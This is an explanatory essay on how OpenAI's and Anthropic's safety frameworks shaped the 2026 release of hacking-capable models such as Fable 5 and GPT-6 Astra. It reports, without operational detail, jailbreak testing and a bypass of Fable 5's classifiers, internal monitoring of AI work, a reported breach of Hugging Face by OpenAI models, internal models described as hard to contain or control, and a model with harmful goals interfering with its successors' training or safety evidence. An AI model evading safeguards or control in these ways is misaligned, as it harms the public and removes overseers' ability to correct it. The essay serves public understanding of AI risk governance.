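OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that describes which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what protection each one requires. In 2026, each company held back a model because of its hacking ability, then released it with new safeguards.

### Release conditions in the two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, sorts dangerous models into two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a High model. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards,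 and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Under this rule a new safeguard can lead directly to a release, much as more reliable engines let airlines fly twin-engine planes on longer routes. But the FAA set a maximum rate of engine failures, while OpenAI relies on its leaders' judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

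In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still plans to keep filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. It must also publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

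In the July policy, Anthropic firmly commits to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors can make such a case and its own protection is weaker than theirs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* warns that other companies could use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but argues that honesty about limits is better than promises a company won't keep.

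None of the policy's four capability thresholds concerns hacking, so Anthropic seems to have gone beyond what the policy required when it held back Mythos Preview.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had similar tools.

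Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted customers to eventually use equally capable models on a large scale. It said this would require safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

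By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards that a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

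Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, these classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, which is the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

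Anthropic said it wanted to bring advanced AI to as many people as possible, as quickly and safely as it could. To release Fable 5 sooner, it accepted classifiers that blocked many harmless requests. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic may have finished its last tests in the week after 2 June, or it may have written too cautiously that day. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the company itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

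Anthropic asked others to test the safeguards. A public programme that rewarded people for finding weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside group found Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattack requests the strongest of any model it had tested. These are Anthropic's summaries of the results. The company acknowledged that it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

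### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The page announcing Fable 5 also includes an apology for the disruption.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

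Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that such a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing a product. It said that almost all releases of leading models would stop if the government treated every company this way. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

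The new classifier probably helped, but the government may also have wanted commitments from Anthropic. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited weeks of talks with "significant progress" and mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models.

### Whether the model would have stayed restricted

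The best evidence that the safeguards led to the release is that Anthropic sold the model with full safeguards to the public while restricting another form of the same model to vetted organisations. It did the same with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Anthropic developed the Fable models, with their safeguards, to release this level of capability more broadly, so wider use was the purpose of this safety work.

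Even without the safeguards, the restriction might have lasted only months. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without protection against misuse. OpenAI released a model with comparable hacking ability in September. Once customers could buy it, Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to lift the restriction, and its framework allows it to consider competitors' models.

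The US government also held back OpenAI for a time by asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic's safeguards may therefore have brought public access to this level of AI forward by about three months. If Fable 5 also led OpenAI to release its model sooner, the effect was larger.

### Harm prevented and harm added

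Fable 5 reached far more people than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations. On 12 June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much to use.

The new users gained a lot. The payments company Stripe reported that in one day, Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on an independent index of AI capability, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. Biologists and chemists gained less at first, because the weaker model answered most of their questions.

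The classifiers seem to have kept most of the dangerous ability away from the public. With the classifiers switched on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. There is no count of real attacks the classifiers prevented.

Whether the safeguards reduced total risk depends on what would have happened without them. In an invented example, 1,000 people try to use the public model for a serious attack, and the safeguards stop 980 of them from getting its help. If Anthropic would otherwise have released the model unprotected, the safeguards cut the number of attackers it helped from 1,000 to 20. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model restricted, the release helped 20 attackers who would not have had access to it. If 15 of those 20 could have got the same help from another company's model, the release made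 a difference to only 5.

Anthropic used this kind of comparison in June to argue that, with its safeguards, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on the market. This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk one release adds, but if every company measures itself against the others, their combined risk can keep rising without any single release seeming to add much. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and uses such a comparison to justify going ahead, it must explain its reasoning publicly and get approval from its board and an independent trust.

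Getting past the classifiers also becomes more dangerous as the models improve. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would gain that higher capability.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level partly as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

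OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the Critical level and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new measures. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to more defenders later.

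Astra is a more direct test of a written release condition than Fable 5, because OpenAI's framework does cover hacking. The condition delayed some work and made OpenAI add protection, but it did not keep the model from the public for long. OpenAI was also revising the framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the revision to Astra and to the July breach of Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. Accounts also differed on who was checking the risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

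### The models held back in November

The safeguards on Fable 5 mainly stop people from misusing the model. They would do much less to stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own, which seems to be a large part of the problem that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI described to Mills in November. Many of those staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

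Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can…*, summarises the report, whose sources said the models were increasingly difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal tests. Researchers had not found a reliable technical solution. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models inside the company, sell narrower products to a limited group of customers or stop training more powerful models.

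These models show that missing safeguards can delay a release, but because they are still being held back, they don't show what would happen if researchers found those safeguards. The Fable 5 and Astra releases suggest that the companies would then release the models quickly. A method that reliably controlled such a model could prevent a disaster inside the company, but it could also lead to the public release of a far more powerful system, with any risks the method had missed.

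### Why an internal model is still a risk

A company that uses a model to write its software or run its research has already deployed it, even if no customer can reach it. Such a model may have access to valuable computers and data, and staff may use it with fewer restrictions than customers would face. Anthropic's framework describes how a model with harmful goals could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence that people use to judge their safety. Thieves might also steal the model, and employees might misuse it.

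Even testing can do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

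OpenAI also began monitoring more of its internal work. Automated systems check for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitored work needs about 20% more computing power, so with a fixed supply it could do about a sixth less of that work.

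This kind of safeguard makes internal use more burdensome, but it can also allow more of it. OpenAI let some paused research resume once it met the new controls, so decisions about research, as well as release, depended on safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model.

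OpenAI has since suggested applying a similar condition to the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed level of capability. The proposal does not specify where the first level would be or how a developer would pass it. A condition on training would cover internal models, unlike a condition on release.

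Anthropic's risk reports must cover some internal models, including any that the company uses for large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The company may already have been using the model for weeks by the time outsiders learn about the danger.

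Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but it also denies people the model's benefits and leaves fewer independent people to notice its faults. The company can still use the model to build more capable ones, so restricting its release may do little to slow the development of dangerous AI.

### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Customers send requests to computers run by Anthropic, OpenAI or an approved partner, where classifiers can check them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own machines. Users can then leave out any separate classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

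A developer also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer on the day the government ordered it to, and added a better classifier before restoring access. If it had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using the original version. A safeguard that justifies offering a model over the internet may therefore not justify publishing its weights.

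Open-weight models have advantages for defenders too. Hugging Face turned to one in July when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation of an attack. Anthropic has tried to reduce such problems by giving approved security teams less restricted access, but teams have to apply first.

If an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, attackers will have little reason to try to get past Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic's restrictions will then have helped mainly by giving defenders time. That time is more useful if people spend it repairing software, but in June Anthropic reported that its partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check and fix them.
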